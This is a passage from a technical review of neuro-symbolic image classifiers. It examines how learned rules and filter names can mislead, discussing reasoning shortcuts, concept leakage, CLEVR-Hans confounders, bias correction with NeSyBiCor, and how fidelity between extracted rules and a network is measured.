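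Adherence rose with the margin on every dataset. This was inevitable because a larger margin adds names, and a filter adheres if any one of its named objects is visible. A filter called `bed_wall_floor` adheres on every image where `bed` would, and also wherever a wall or a floor is visible. A name that listed every object would reach 100% adherence but be uninformative. The comparison between training methods is more useful because filters trained with Elite BackProp had fewer names at every margin and still adhered more often overall.

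The test also omits the cases most likely to show that a filter has the wrong name. It leaves out misclassified images, where a filter may well have responded to the wrong thing. It examines only filters that are on, so it can't detect a bed filter that stays off in a room with a bed. This matters because the rules often use "not". Five of the eight filter conditions in the kitchen rule and its exceptions require a filter to be off. Finally, the researchers judged the images by eye, knowing which objects they were looking for.

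### A bathroom is a room without a bed or a refrigerator

Padalkar and Gupta used the same naming procedure for NeSyViT, with heat maps of the transformer's attention in place of feature maps. Here is their program for three kinds of room:

```
bedroom(X)  :- bed1(X).
bathroom(X) :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
kitchen(X)  :- refrigerator2(X).
```

On its own, the second rule would make a bathroom of any picture without kitchen equipment, including most bedrooms. But the program stops at the first rule that holds, so it only reaches the second rule if the bed unit is off. These are all the possible cases:

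| Bed unit | Water cooler, tray, refrigerator and range unit | Second refrigerator unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on or off | on or off | bedroom |
| off | off | on or off | bathroom |
| off | on | on | kitchen |
| off | on | off | no rule holds |

The program can therefore classify a picture as a bathroom without detecting a bath, a toilet or anything else. If neither of the first two units responded to a photograph of a beach, the program would classify it as a bathroom. As with ERIC's rule for streets, this does no harm as long as every picture shows one of the known classes.

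The labels in the rules are less reliable than the logic. Only the bed unit corresponds to a clear concept, and Padalkar and Gupta warn that some labels can mislead. They attribute this to the vision transformer, whose units often respond to several regions and concepts at once.

A second program for the same three rooms, in their appendix, shows how misleading a label can be:

```
bedroom(X)  :- not shower_screen1(X).
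bathroom(X) :- not refrigerator1_kitchen_island1_range1_
                   countertop1_person1_wall1_air_conditioning1(X).
kitchen(X)  :- not bathtub1_mirror1(X).
```

Taken literally, the first rule would classify almost every kitchen as a bedroom, since kitchens don't have shower screens. The three classes are the same size, so accuracy could not be much higher than 67%. Yet the five runs on these rooms averaged 99%, with no visible variation. If this program is typical, the "shower screen" unit must be on for nearly all kitchens as well as nearly all bathrooms, so "not a bedroom" would be a better name for it.

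The long name in the second rule can't be taken literally either, because neither way of reading it is compatible with high accuracy. If it means "any of these seven things", the unit is on for every bathroom with a wall, so the rule almost never applies to a bathroom. If it means "all seven", the unit is off for a kitchen with nobody in it, so the rule counts that kitchen as a bathroom.

The program for ten rooms has two units with "bed" in their names. These are the rules that use them, in order, with seven other rules omitted:

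```
bedroom(X)      :- bed1(X), not bed2(X).
home_office(X)  :- bed1(X).
waiting_room(X) :- bed2(X), not bathtub1(X).
```

The program classifies a picture with `bed1` on and `bed2` off as a bedroom before it reaches the second of these rules, so if `bed1` is on at the second rule, `bed2` must be on too. The two units therefore form a code for three classes: `bed1` alone means a bedroom, both together mean a home office, and `bed2` without `bed1` can mean a waiting room. Rules on this dataset are 94% accurate on average, which would be very unlikely if home offices and waiting rooms had to contain beds.

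### Reasoning shortcuts

Designers can write the rule first and then train the detectors it needs, instead of naming units after training. Many neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, start from rules and train the detectors using only class labels, because annotating every object is expensive. Each predicate then has a name from the start, and people naturally expect training to give it the matching meaning.

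*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews why the predicates in a rule often don't mean what their names suggest. In a *reasoning shortcut*, a model predicts the labels accurately and satisfies the rule but attaches the wrong meanings to the predicates.

A small case is easy to prove. Suppose each picture contains one object, and a picture is positive if the object is red and a triangle. Let r(x) be 1 if the object in picture x is red and 0 otherwise, and let t(x) be 1 if it is a triangle and 0 otherwise. The correct label is r(x) · t(x). Now suppose the network learns the two detectors the wrong way round:

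red detector: R(x) = t(x),
triangle detector: T(x) = r(x).

The system's answer is R(x) · T(x) = t(x) · r(x) = r(x) · t(x), which is the correct label for every possible picture. Training on class labels measures only errors in the answer, so it gives the swapped detectors the same score as the correct ones, and more labelled pictures won't help. But for a blue triangle, the system reports an object that is red and not a triangle. If someone reuses the red detector in a new rule, "positive if red", the new rule will pick out triangles.

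Swapping is one of many possible shortcuts. An object can be a red triangle, a red non-triangle, a non-red triangle, or neither red nor a triangle. The system must describe red triangles correctly to get their label right. It can describe each of the other three kinds as any one of the three without changing a label, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the descriptions. One of these is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, a group of M descriptions that lead to the same label multiplies the number of assignments by M^M, so the number of shortcuts grows very quickly with the size of the vocabulary.

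The same thing can happen with photographs. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. A network can confuse the two and still stop at the right times, but its explanation will sometimes be "red light" when there is only a pedestrian. This becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving.

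A rule can also hold because its condition is never met. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a test in which a network has to learn the handwritten digit 6 without labelled examples. Instead, it gets the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6, by never recognising a 9 in an upside-down picture.

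### When do class labels fix the meanings?

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether the words in a rule have their usual meanings depends on the rule, the range of training pictures, what the network can compute, and the loss it minimises. The red-triangle example shows how the range of pictures and what the network can compute affect those meanings.

Suppose the red detector receives only the object's average colour, and the triangle detector receives only its outline. Then the red detector cannot detect shape, and the triangle detector cannot detect colour. Both detectors must be on for red triangles to be classified correctly. The triangle detector is then also on for blue triangles, because they have the same outlines. Blue triangles are negative, so the red detector must be off for blue. Red circles are also negative, so by the same argument the triangle detector must be off for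 circles. If the data also include triangles in the other colours and the other shapes in red, all 26 shortcuts disappear.

This only works if the training pictures include objects like the blue triangle. If every triangle in them were red, a "red" detector that was on for every object would still get all the labels right, because the triangle detector alone would be enough to predict them.

Marconato and colleagues also present a more general result, which Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2025. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, in which the system always gives the same wrong description to the same kind of object, then any model that fits the labels as well as possible must have correct detectors, at least for pictures like those in training. The result requires that a system can't become more certain of a label by hedging between descriptions that imply different labels, and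 standard probabilistic logic meets this condition. If deterministic shortcuts exist, they are the same for every way of combining the network with the logic, so switching to another system doesn't remove them.

Checking a rule set for shortcuts can be treated as a puzzle, as Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, do. They ask how many ways of assigning meanings to a network's outputs satisfy all the rules. In their first example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third add up to 3. If each output has a different digit, eight assignments work and only one is intended. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two. (Takemura and colleagues give four, which is the right number if outputs may share a digit.)

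A task can only be free of shortcuts if swapping two meanings always breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that this condition is not enough, because rotating three or more meanings may still satisfy every rule. For example, three colours could be arranged in a circle, from red to yellow to blue and back to red, with a picture's class being the number of steps from its first object's colour to its second's. Swapping red and yellow gives wrong answers, but renaming every colour as the next one in the circle leaves all the step counts unchanged.

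They also prove that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for all rule sets. For a small vocabulary, such as a handful of colours and shapes, the check should still be practical. Before training starts, their program uses a logic solver to search for a second assignment that satisfies the rules. If it finds one, a repair program adds constraints until only the intended assignment is left.

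### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to label a few examples of the concepts themselves. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with as little as one labelled image per concept. Their network turns each image into a vector, and the average vector of a concept's labelled images becomes its prototype. For an image at distance d_c from the prototype of concept c, the probability of that concept is

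p(c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²),

where the sum runs over all the competing concepts k, such as the three colours. The class labels and the rule still guide training, but each correction now also depends on which prototypes the image resembles.

The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 scores for the concepts. DeepProbLog is a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

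| Task | Class labels only | Network first trained on the labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kandinsky-style shapes and colours | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For shapes and colours, prototypes were only slightly better than ordinary training on the labelled images, so most of the gain came from having concept labels at all. In the first two tasks, the ordinary training also used more than 150 altered copies of those images. For driving scenes, the concepts were still mostly wrong even with 126 annotated images. The score doubled, but it varied by about 0.15 between runs, so the improvement may be partly luck. The prototypes more clearly reduced the tendency to merge different concepts into one, from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is best.

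Every concept needs its own labelled example. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one of the shape and colour concepts without a label, DeepProbLog's F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65. With two unlabelled concepts, it fell to 0.42.

They also tried three older remedies on the digits. One makes the network reconstruct its input, another uses an entropy term to discourage it from relying on only a few concepts, and the third labels every image of a 4 or a 9. Used alone, none raised DeepProbLog's F1 score above 0.07, but all three together raised it to 0.98. With another system, Semantic Loss, the same combination reached only 0.35, while prototypes reached 0.98.

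Takemura and Inoue tried to improve the training itself. They tie each output of the network to one logical statement, so that when a rule is broken, training directly corrects the output responsible. They report fewer shortcuts than with established systems that use softer probabilities, but their method can't remove the ambiguity in the rules. One of their tasks has only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network that reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 gets all four right, and so does one that reads them as 4, 1 and 2. The method can make training more likely to find the intended reading, but the sums can't be used to check whether it did.

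### Why annotated detectors are safer

αILP avoids most of this problem because its detector learns from annotated figures and stays fixed while αILP learns the rules. If the detector swapped "red" and "triangle", its error on those figures would rise at once. This is the best reason to take the words in αILP's clauses at face value.

The annotations fix the meanings of the words only for pictures like the annotated ones. If triangles are the only shapes with pointed tops in those pictures, a "triangle" detector that responds to pointed tops makes no errors until a picture contains a star or a kite.

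The problem is worse when a system learns both the detectors and the rules from class labels. It could swap the detectors for red and blue, and swap the two words in the clause to match. The printed rule would then be "positive if it contains a blue triangle", but the system would still correctly classify every picture of a red triangle. Bortolotti and colleagues call such cases joint reasoning shortcuts, as Takemura and colleagues note.

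### Concept leakage

A detector can also identify its concept correctly and still pass on information beyond the concept it is named for. This is called concept leakage, and it can happen because detectors output fractions, not just "yes" or "no".

Suppose the true class is "contains a large red triangle", but the vocabulary has no predicate for size. The best available clause requires a red triangle. The system multiplies the red and triangle detector values and classifies the image as positive if the product exceeds 0.5. If class labels help train the red detector, it can learn to score large red objects higher than small ones.

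| Object | Red | Triangle | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red triangle | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 | positive |
| Small red triangle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 | negative |
| Large blue triangle | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 | negative |

All three answers are correct. The red detector would also pass a check against colour annotations, since it gives more than 0.5 to both red objects and less to the blue one. Yet the system distinguishes large triangles from small ones, even though the clause contains nothing about size.

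One check is to round the detector values to 0 or 1 before applying the clause. Here both red triangles would score 1, and the system would misclassify the small one. A drop in accuracy after rounding suggests that the fractions carried extra information. αILP's detector is fixed and never receives the class labels, so it isn't trained to encode class information in the fractions.

NeSyViT rounds its outputs to "on" or "off" before it learns any rules, so fractional values can't leak extra information into them. But combinations of "on" and "off" can also carry information that the units' names don't suggest. For example, two units named "bed" together identify a home office.

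### Names from a language model

γILP, the system in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, uses no annotations of colours or shapes. It first cuts out every object in a Kandinsky pattern and converts each one to a vector with a pre-trained network. It then sorts the vectors into clusters of similar objects and learns rules about which clusters occur together in positive pictures. The clustering and the rules train at the same time.

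The rules initially contain placeholders instead of named predicates. For the two-pair pattern, in which one pair of objects matches in shape and colour and the other only in shape, γILP learned two rules:

```
pos :- p1(V,R).
pos :- p2(X,Y).
```

Each variable stands for one cluster. γILP counts the placeholder `p1(V,R)` as true when a picture contains an object from cluster V and an object from cluster R, although the placeholder looks like a relation between two objects.

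To name the placeholders, the researchers showed sample objects from the clusters to language models and asked how the two sets were related. The answer for `p1` was "same shape (triangle) with different colors", and for `p2` it was the same with circles. A last step merged the two into one rule:

```
pos :- same_shape_and_different_colour(X,Y).
```

The merged rule covers every positive picture (a recall of 1), because every two-pair picture contains two objects that match only in shape. But its precision is below 1, because some negative pictures contain such objects too. For instance, if the two objects in each pair differ in colour, the picture is negative but satisfies the rule. The rule is too general because it leaves out the second pair.

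The merged rule also differs from the one γILP learned. Going by their names, `p1` and `p2` cover only triangles and circles. If the pair with different colours consists of squares, the merged rule holds, but `p1` and `p2` may both be false. The language model described two clusters, and the merging step broadened that description into a claim about shapes in general.

The experiments were very small, with 30 training pictures and 30 test pictures for each pattern. The researchers ran each one ten times and reported the highest accuracy, which was 75% on two pairs with a vision transformer as the pre-trained network, and 64% with another type of network. Taking the best of ten runs raises the score noticeably, since the best of ten programs guessing at random on 30 balanced pictures would average about 64%. It would reach 75% in only about 3% of such experiments, so the 75% result is probably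 not luck, but the 64% result could easily be.

On two simpler patterns, "contains something red" and "contains a triangle", γILP reached 100% with the vision transformer, and the merged rules were exactly right. Good names are evidently possible without annotations, at least when a single property defines the class. On two pairs, however, another rule had a placeholder with the sensible name "different color, shape in triangle", but the rule's precision was 0.5, as expected on balanced data for a rule unrelated to the class.

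The researchers found that the three language models they tested gave equivalent names, and took this as evidence that the placeholders are easy to translate. But the full answers differ. For a cluster of triangles, GPT-5 answered that they were all triangles, Gemini 2.5 Pro that they were all isosceles triangles, and o3 added that they all pointed upwards. All three descriptions can be true of the same pictures, but the rules "contains a triangle" and "contains a triangle that points upwards" give different results for a picture of an upside-down triangle. A language model shown only members of a cluster can identify what they have in common, but not which of those properties an object needs to belong. For that, it would also need near misses, such as a triangle that the system had put in another cluster.

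## Can a learned rule reveal reliance on a spurious feature?

Even if every word in a rule has its intended meaning, the training pictures may not determine which conditions belong in the rule. The main test for this problem is CLEVR-Hans, the set of rendered scenes from which the earlier example of the large grey cube came. Stammer and colleagues made these scenes with the software for CLEVR, an older collection of pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The name CLEVR-Hans refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

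### The scenes and the confounders

The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes. In two of them, a confounder correlates with the class in the training and validation scenes but not in the test scenes.

| Class | True definition | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large cube and large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | the large cube has any colour |
| 2 | small metal cube and small sphere | the small sphere is always metal | the small sphere is metal or rubber |
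| 3 | large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | no confounder | no confounder |

Each class has 3,000 training scenes, 750 validation scenes and 750 test scenes, and each scene contains three to ten objects. A scene can meet part of another class's definition, such as having a large cube without a large cylinder, but never all of it.

A classifier that depends on a confounder should do well on the validation scenes and badly on the test scenes. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The figures for αILP and NEUMANN use an easier scoring method, explained below.

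| Classifier | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.55 | 70.34 |
| CNN with feedback on heat maps | 99.69 | 70.77 |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.55 | 81.71 |
| Neuro-symbolic model with feedback on symbolic explanations | 100.00 | 91.31 |
| αILP | 97.58 | 97.52 |
| NEUMANN | 96.67 | 97.43 |

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) measures how well a model resists shortcuts by the gap between the two columns. The gap shows that a model relies on something that changed between the two sets, but doesn't identify it.

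The CNN's accuracy suggests that it relied on the grey cube. The scenes use eight colours, so a network that recognised class 1 only when the large cube was grey, and made no other mistakes, would recognise about one in eight test scenes of that class. Its overall accuracy would be (12.5 + 100 + 100)/3 ≈ 70.8%, or slightly more if some scenes contained a second large cube that was grey. The CNN scored 70.34%. Stammer and colleagues also found that its main difficulty was the grey cube in class 1, and that the metal sphere in class 2 caused it little trouble.

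### Correcting a model through its explanations

Stammer and colleagues' neuro-symbolic model uses two neural networks and no clauses. The first, slot attention, was trained beforehand on the original CLEVR scenes. It turns a picture into a table with a row for each object and columns for attributes such as "large", "cube" and "grey". The second, a Set Transformer, predicts the class from the table. It treats the objects as a set, so their order makes no difference.

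The explanation is another table of the same shape, which gives the importance of each entry. Stammer and colleagues compute it with Integrated Gradients, a method that starts from a table of zeros and gradually increases every entry to its actual value. If zⱼ is an entry and g is the network's score for the class, the importance of the entry is

zⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂zⱼ dα,

where α runs from 0 (the empty table) to 1 (the actual table). Negative results count as 0. Unlike a heat map, this table has separate entries for "grey" and "cube", even though both describe the same pixels. But an attribute that an object lacks has zⱼ = 0 and therefore no importance, so the explanation can't show that the network relied on something being absent.

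To correct the model, a user marks which entries should matter. Training then adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

λ · (1/N) · Σ (mark − importance)²,

summed over all entries of all N training scenes, where a mark is 1 or 0 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the importances for a cube are 0.3 for "large", 0.3 for "cube" and 0.9 for "grey", and the user marks them 1, 1 and 0. The cube adds 0.49 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.79 to the sum. If the importance of "grey" fell to 0.1, it would add only 0.99.

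This feedback raised test accuracy from 81.71% to 91.31%. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from perception, because accuracy was nearly perfect when the researchers gave the second network the true attributes. However, the feedback came from a simulated user who knew the true definition of every class and marked the training scenes accordingly. The experiment shows that the model can learn from correct explanations, but a user with that knowledge could write the three clauses by hand.

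For the CNN, the simulated user gave the same kind of feedback by marking the regions of the picture that contained the relevant objects. Test accuracy rose by less than half a point. The CNN may already have been relying on the right cube but using the wrong property of it. Feedback about regions can't correct this, because the cube's colour and shape are in the same place.

### One correction for every scene

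Stammer and colleagues also tested feedback that requires much less knowledge. The simulated user gave one instruction for all scenes and classes, never to use the colour grey. The training penalty depended on how sensitive the network's output was to changes in the "grey" entries.

| | Class 1, test | All classes, test |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 52.98 ± 9.60 | 81.71 ± 3.09 |
| With the instruction | 83.50 ± 8.44 | 83.26 ± 6.46 |

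The instruction greatly improved the result for class 1 but barely changed the overall result, so the other classes must have got worse. The classes are the same size, so the overall figure should be the average of the three. Classes 2 and 3 must have averaged about 96% before the instruction and 83% after. Neither class's definition mentions grey, and it isn't clear why their results got worse. The penalty may have interfered with training more generally. The overall gain of 1.55 points is small compared with the variation between runs.

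A broader instruction, such as never to use colour, would not work here because class 3 depends on blue and yellow. de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, describe the same difficulty with material, which can matter for one object in a class definition and not for another. Their system classifies a scene by comparing it with earlier cases. They combine attributes into larger features, such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere", and select among those, so the system can keep the material of the cube and ignore that of the sphere. But if the selection used only scenes in which every small sphere was metal, "small metal sphere" would look just as useful as "small sphere".

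CLEVR-Hans7, the larger version, has seven classes, four of them confounded, and some class definitions involve counting or position. Feedback on symbolic explanations raised the neuro-symbolic model's test accuracy from 90.97% to 94.96%. Feedback on heat maps raised the CNN's accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, a larger gain than on the smaller version. The symbolic explanations improved least for the two classes that require counting objects with particular attributes, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to the Set Transformer's limited ability to count.

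### Putting αILP on the same scale

αILP's 97.52% isn't directly comparable with the accuracies of Stammer and colleagues' models. Those models choose one of three classes, so guessing gives 33%. αILP solves three separate problems, each of which asks whether a scene belongs to one particular class, and its figure is the average of the three. Two-thirds of the scenes in each problem are negative, so a program that always answered "no" would score 67%.

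We can convert the other results to αILP's scale. When a three-class model mistakes class 1 for class 2, it gives the wrong answer to two of the three yes-or-no questions ("is it class 1?" and "is it class 2?") and the right answer to the third. Hence

average yes-or-no accuracy = 1 − (2/3) × (three-class error rate).

This gives 80.2% for the CNN, 87.8% for the neuro-symbolic model, and 94.2% for the neuro-symbolic model with full feedback. αILP still scores higher, but its lead over the corrected model shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.3.

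αILP also had no information about which features were confounders, whereas the corrected model had the true definitions. Shindo and colleagues conclude that αILP is robust to confounding. Whether that is a general property of the method depends on why its clause for class 1 leaves out grey.

### Why does the clause leave out grey?

*Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* prints the clause that NEUMANN found for class 1. Here it is, followed by a rival that adds the confounder:

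```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), size(O1,large), shape(O1,cube),
          in(O2,X), size(O2,large), shape(O2,cylinder).

pos(X) :- in(O1,X), size(O1,large), shape(O1,cube), colour(O1,grey),
          in(O2,X), size(O2,large), shape(O2,cylinder).
```

αILP's clause can't require grey either. If it did, αILP would miss most test scenes of class 1, and its average over the three problems could not exceed about 91%, even with perfect answers on the other two.

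If the perception module makes no mistakes, the two clauses give the same result for all 9,000 training and 2,250 validation scenes. Every positive scene has a large grey cube and a large cylinder, so both clauses hold. No negative scene has a large cube of any colour together with a large cylinder, so both clauses fail. The scenes therefore give no reason to prefer the correct clause.

The negative scenes can't show whether grey is part of the definition of class 1, but they can show that blue is part of the definition of class 3. A negative scene may contain a large red sphere and a small yellow sphere, and a clause without `colour(O1,blue)` would wrongly accept it.

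NEUMANN's designers attribute its good test results, and αILP's, to starting with a short search and lengthening it while checking validation accuracy, as described earlier. But the large cube is grey in the validation scenes too, so this check gives no reason to reject the rival clause, which adds the condition that the cube is grey, and could even favour it. Suppose the perception module mistakes a small red cube for a large one in a scene that also has a large cylinder. The correct clause wrongly accepts the scene, while the rival rejects it because the cube is red. If the module detects grey reliably, adding the condition removes some errors on the validation scenes and creates none.

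The decision must therefore come from the limit on the search or from the scoring of clauses. These are αILP's published settings, with the number of conditions in NEUMANN's clauses (excluding `in`):

| Class | Conditions in the clause | With the confounder added | αILP's search rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | no confounder | 7 |

αILP's settings for Kandinsky patterns allowed one more round than the pattern's clause had conditions, even when that clause had only one condition. The published count of five rounds may therefore include a step that adds no usable condition. If so, the search limit alone excluded the clause with grey, which was one condition too long.

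If the search could reach the longer clause, which includes grey, the scoring must have favoured the shorter one. Each condition multiplies a clause's score by a probability, so adding grey lowers the score of a positive scene by 1% when the detector is 99% confident in the colour. This would give the shorter clause a very small advantage on positive scenes, but negative scenes would tend to favour the longer one. The search limit seems the more likely explanation, though this is an inference from the settings. Under either explanation, the rule omits grey because of the designers' choices rather than the training scenes.

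*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), which describes a system that combines ILP with a multimodal language model, attributes NEUMANN's success on CLEVR-Hans to pre-trained perception and carefully designed background knowledge. Neither can explain the published result, because NEUMANN's designers supplied no background knowledge for these classes, and its slot attention had the same design and training as the one in Stammer and colleagues' neuro-symbolic model, which did rely on grey. NEUMANN differs from that model in how it gets from attributes to a class.

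### When short rules favour the confounder

A limit on length helps with class 1 because the confounder makes the correct clause longer. It would do harm if the confounder allowed a shorter clause. CLEVR-Hans3 already contains such a clause:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), size(O1,large), shape(O1,cube), colour(O1,grey).
```

This clause has three conditions, one fewer than the correct clause, and it accepts every positive training scene. It also accepts any negative scene that contains a large grey cube. If the other objects in a scene have random attributes, each has a 1 in 48 chance of being a large grey cube (two sizes, three shapes and eight colours). A negative scene has on average between four and five such objects, so about 9% of negative scenes would contain one. The clause would then be right for about 94% of the validation scenes but only about 67% of the test scenes, where always answering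 "no" would do just as well.

Someone who increased the search length gradually and considered 94% good enough would stop at this clause. αILP avoided this clause because its search continued to a longer one with higher validation accuracy. With real photographs, 94% may be the best anyone can expect, so there might be no sign that the search had stopped too early.

With a stronger confounder, αILP would fail to learn the intended rule. If every training scene of class 1 contained a purple object and no other scene did, `colour(O1,purple)` would be a perfect one-condition rule. αILP would find it in the first round, and with validation accuracy near its maximum, there would be no reason to search further. Anyone who read the clause would see the reliance on purple, which is a real advantage over a CNN, but αILP would still depend on the confounder.

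αILP's clause for class 1 is therefore good evidence about αILP, because αILP uses it to compute its answers. It doesn't show that the training scenes require a rule without grey, since a rule with grey fits them too. Nor does it describe a CNN trained on the same scenes. The CNN's test results suggest that it depended heavily on grey, and a reader who took αILP's clause as an explanation of the CNN would miss exactly that.

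### How many rules fit equally well?

The number of rules that fit the data can grow exponentially with the number of confounders. Suppose a clause is complete and consistent on the training data, and k further conditions hold for the relevant objects in every positive picture. Adding any subset of these conditions to the clause keeps the positives covered and can't make it accept a new negative, so at least 2^k clauses fit the data perfectly. With one confounder there are at least two, and with ten there are at least 1,024. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity of equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

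More pictures from the same source help only if the rules classify some of them differently. If one large cube in a hundred were not grey, about 300 positive scenes would give a 95% chance of including at least one such cube. If the large cube is always grey, no number of scenes from that source is enough, but a single positive scene in which it is red would rule out every clause that requires it to be grey.

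The same choice between rules arises in training a neural network, although the learned rule isn't written out. Stammer and colleagues trained their neuro-symbolic model five times on the same scenes, each time from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.27 points on the confounded validation scenes but 9.60 points on test scenes of class 1, where the cube's colour had changed. The runs had evidently come to depend on grey to different degrees, so the explanations from one run could be a poor guide to the others.

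Extracted rules can also vary. Padalkar and Gupta's two programs classify the same three kinds of room, but one recognises a bedroom by a "bed" unit and the other by the absence of a "shower screen". Part of the difference may come from the networks rather than the choice of rules, because NeSyViT retrains the transformer before extracting rules.

αILP's results are steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.81 points on the test scenes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a learner that always settles ties in the same way will return the same rule every time, whether or not the rule is correct. If the length limit excludes grey in one run, it will exclude grey in all of them. A more informative test would change the search length, the vocabulary or the sample of scenes and see which conditions survive. Shindo and colleagues' additional experiments measured running time instead.

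Whether grey counts as a confounder depends on how people define the task. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) also uses a version of CLEVR-Hans3 with a single object in each scene, where class 1 is a large grey cube, so a clause that left out grey would be wrong. The same training picture of a large grey cube could belong to either task, so a learner can't infer from it which definition its users have in mind.

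The meanings of the predicates can be just as uncertain as the choice of conditions. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), class labels alone can't, in general, identify the correct concepts, which is the reasoning shortcut problem described earlier. αILP's detector, which is trained on annotations, prevents this problem on CLEVR-Hans, but it doesn't help choose between two clauses whose predicates are all correctly grounded.

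A learner could at least report the uncertainty by printing both the shortest clause that fits and the longest one, which contains every condition that the positive scenes share. For class 1, the longer clause would include `colour(O1,grey)`. A person comparing the two would see that the data don't determine whether the cube must be grey, and could settle this from knowledge of the task or by labelling a scene with a red cube.

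### Removing a bias found in extracted rules

Rules extracted from a network can suggest a bias in the same way. Sawant and Krejčí illustrate NeSyFOLD with a rule for bedrooms that requires a bed and a pillow and rules out a sink. A bedroom with a sink is still a bedroom, so the condition may work on the training photographs only because most of those with sinks show bathrooms or kitchens.

NeSyBiCor is a system for acting on such an objection. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*. It works in four steps:

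1. NeSyFOLD extracts rules from a trained CNN, and a person reads them.
2. The person states, as logical constraints, which concepts the rules for a class should not use and which they should.
3. The program represents each of these concepts as a vector and retrains the CNN. An extra loss pushes the filters away from the vectors of unwanted concepts and towards those of wanted ones.
4. NeSyFOLD extracts a new set of rules, which the researchers check against the constraints.

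In tests on photographs of places, the new rules largely satisfied the constraints and were much shorter, and accuracy fell only slightly. This correction is more realistic than the one on CLEVR-Hans because the person responds to a suspicious condition without having to define every class completely.

In the CLEVR-Hans test scenes, grey is no longer linked to the class, so a model that stops relying on grey should become more accurate. But if the test photographs contain the same bias as the training photographs, a successful correction may lower accuracy, because the network no longer uses a feature that still predicts the class. A small drop in accuracy could therefore mean either that the correction succeeded or that it changed very little.

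The new rules are not conclusive either. If the word "sink" disappears from them, the retrained network may have stopped using sinks, or it may detect them with filters with other names. NeSyFOLD also appears to learn its rules from the true labels, so a rule could omit sinks while the network's final layers still used them. Testing the network on photographs of bedrooms with sinks would give more direct evidence. If it still treats a sink as a sign against bedrooms, it should misclassify these photographs more often than photographs of otherwise similar bedrooms without sinks.

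## How can a rule be tested against the model it describes?

The easiest test is to run the rule and the model on the same pictures and count how often they agree. Stronger tests change the pictures or switch off parts of the model. The strictest is a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, but it takes far more work and suits fewer models.

Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, list common measures for evaluating a set of rules. Fidelity is the only one that compares the rules with the model. Completeness is whether the rules cover every example, correctness is the share of examples they classify correctly, and robustness is whether their answers stay the same after small changes to the input.

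### What agreement can prove

When there are only two classes, two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a network is 97% accurate and its rules are 92% accurate, as in NeSyFOLD's results for bathrooms and bedrooms. Out of 100 pictures, the network gets 3 wrong and the rules get 8 wrong. If these are 11 different pictures, the two agree on 89. If the network's 3 errors are all among the rules' 8, they differ on only 5 pictures and agree on 95. In general, for accuracies a and b,

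|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

Fidelity therefore had to fall between 89% and 95%. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the expected fidelity would be 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.08 ≈ 89.5%. The reported 93% is only 3.5 points higher.

If m is the share of pictures that both classifiers get wrong, their agreement is 0.89 + 2m, so a fidelity of 93% gives m = 0.02. The rules therefore repeated about two of every three errors the network made. This is some evidence of a connection, but the shared errors could also occur because some photographs are hard to classify. A bathroom with a wide padded bench, for example, might look like a bedroom to almost any classifier.

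One way to control for hard pictures is to train a second network on the same data from different starting weights. If the rules agree with the second network as often as with the first, their fidelity score is not evidence that they capture anything specific to the first.

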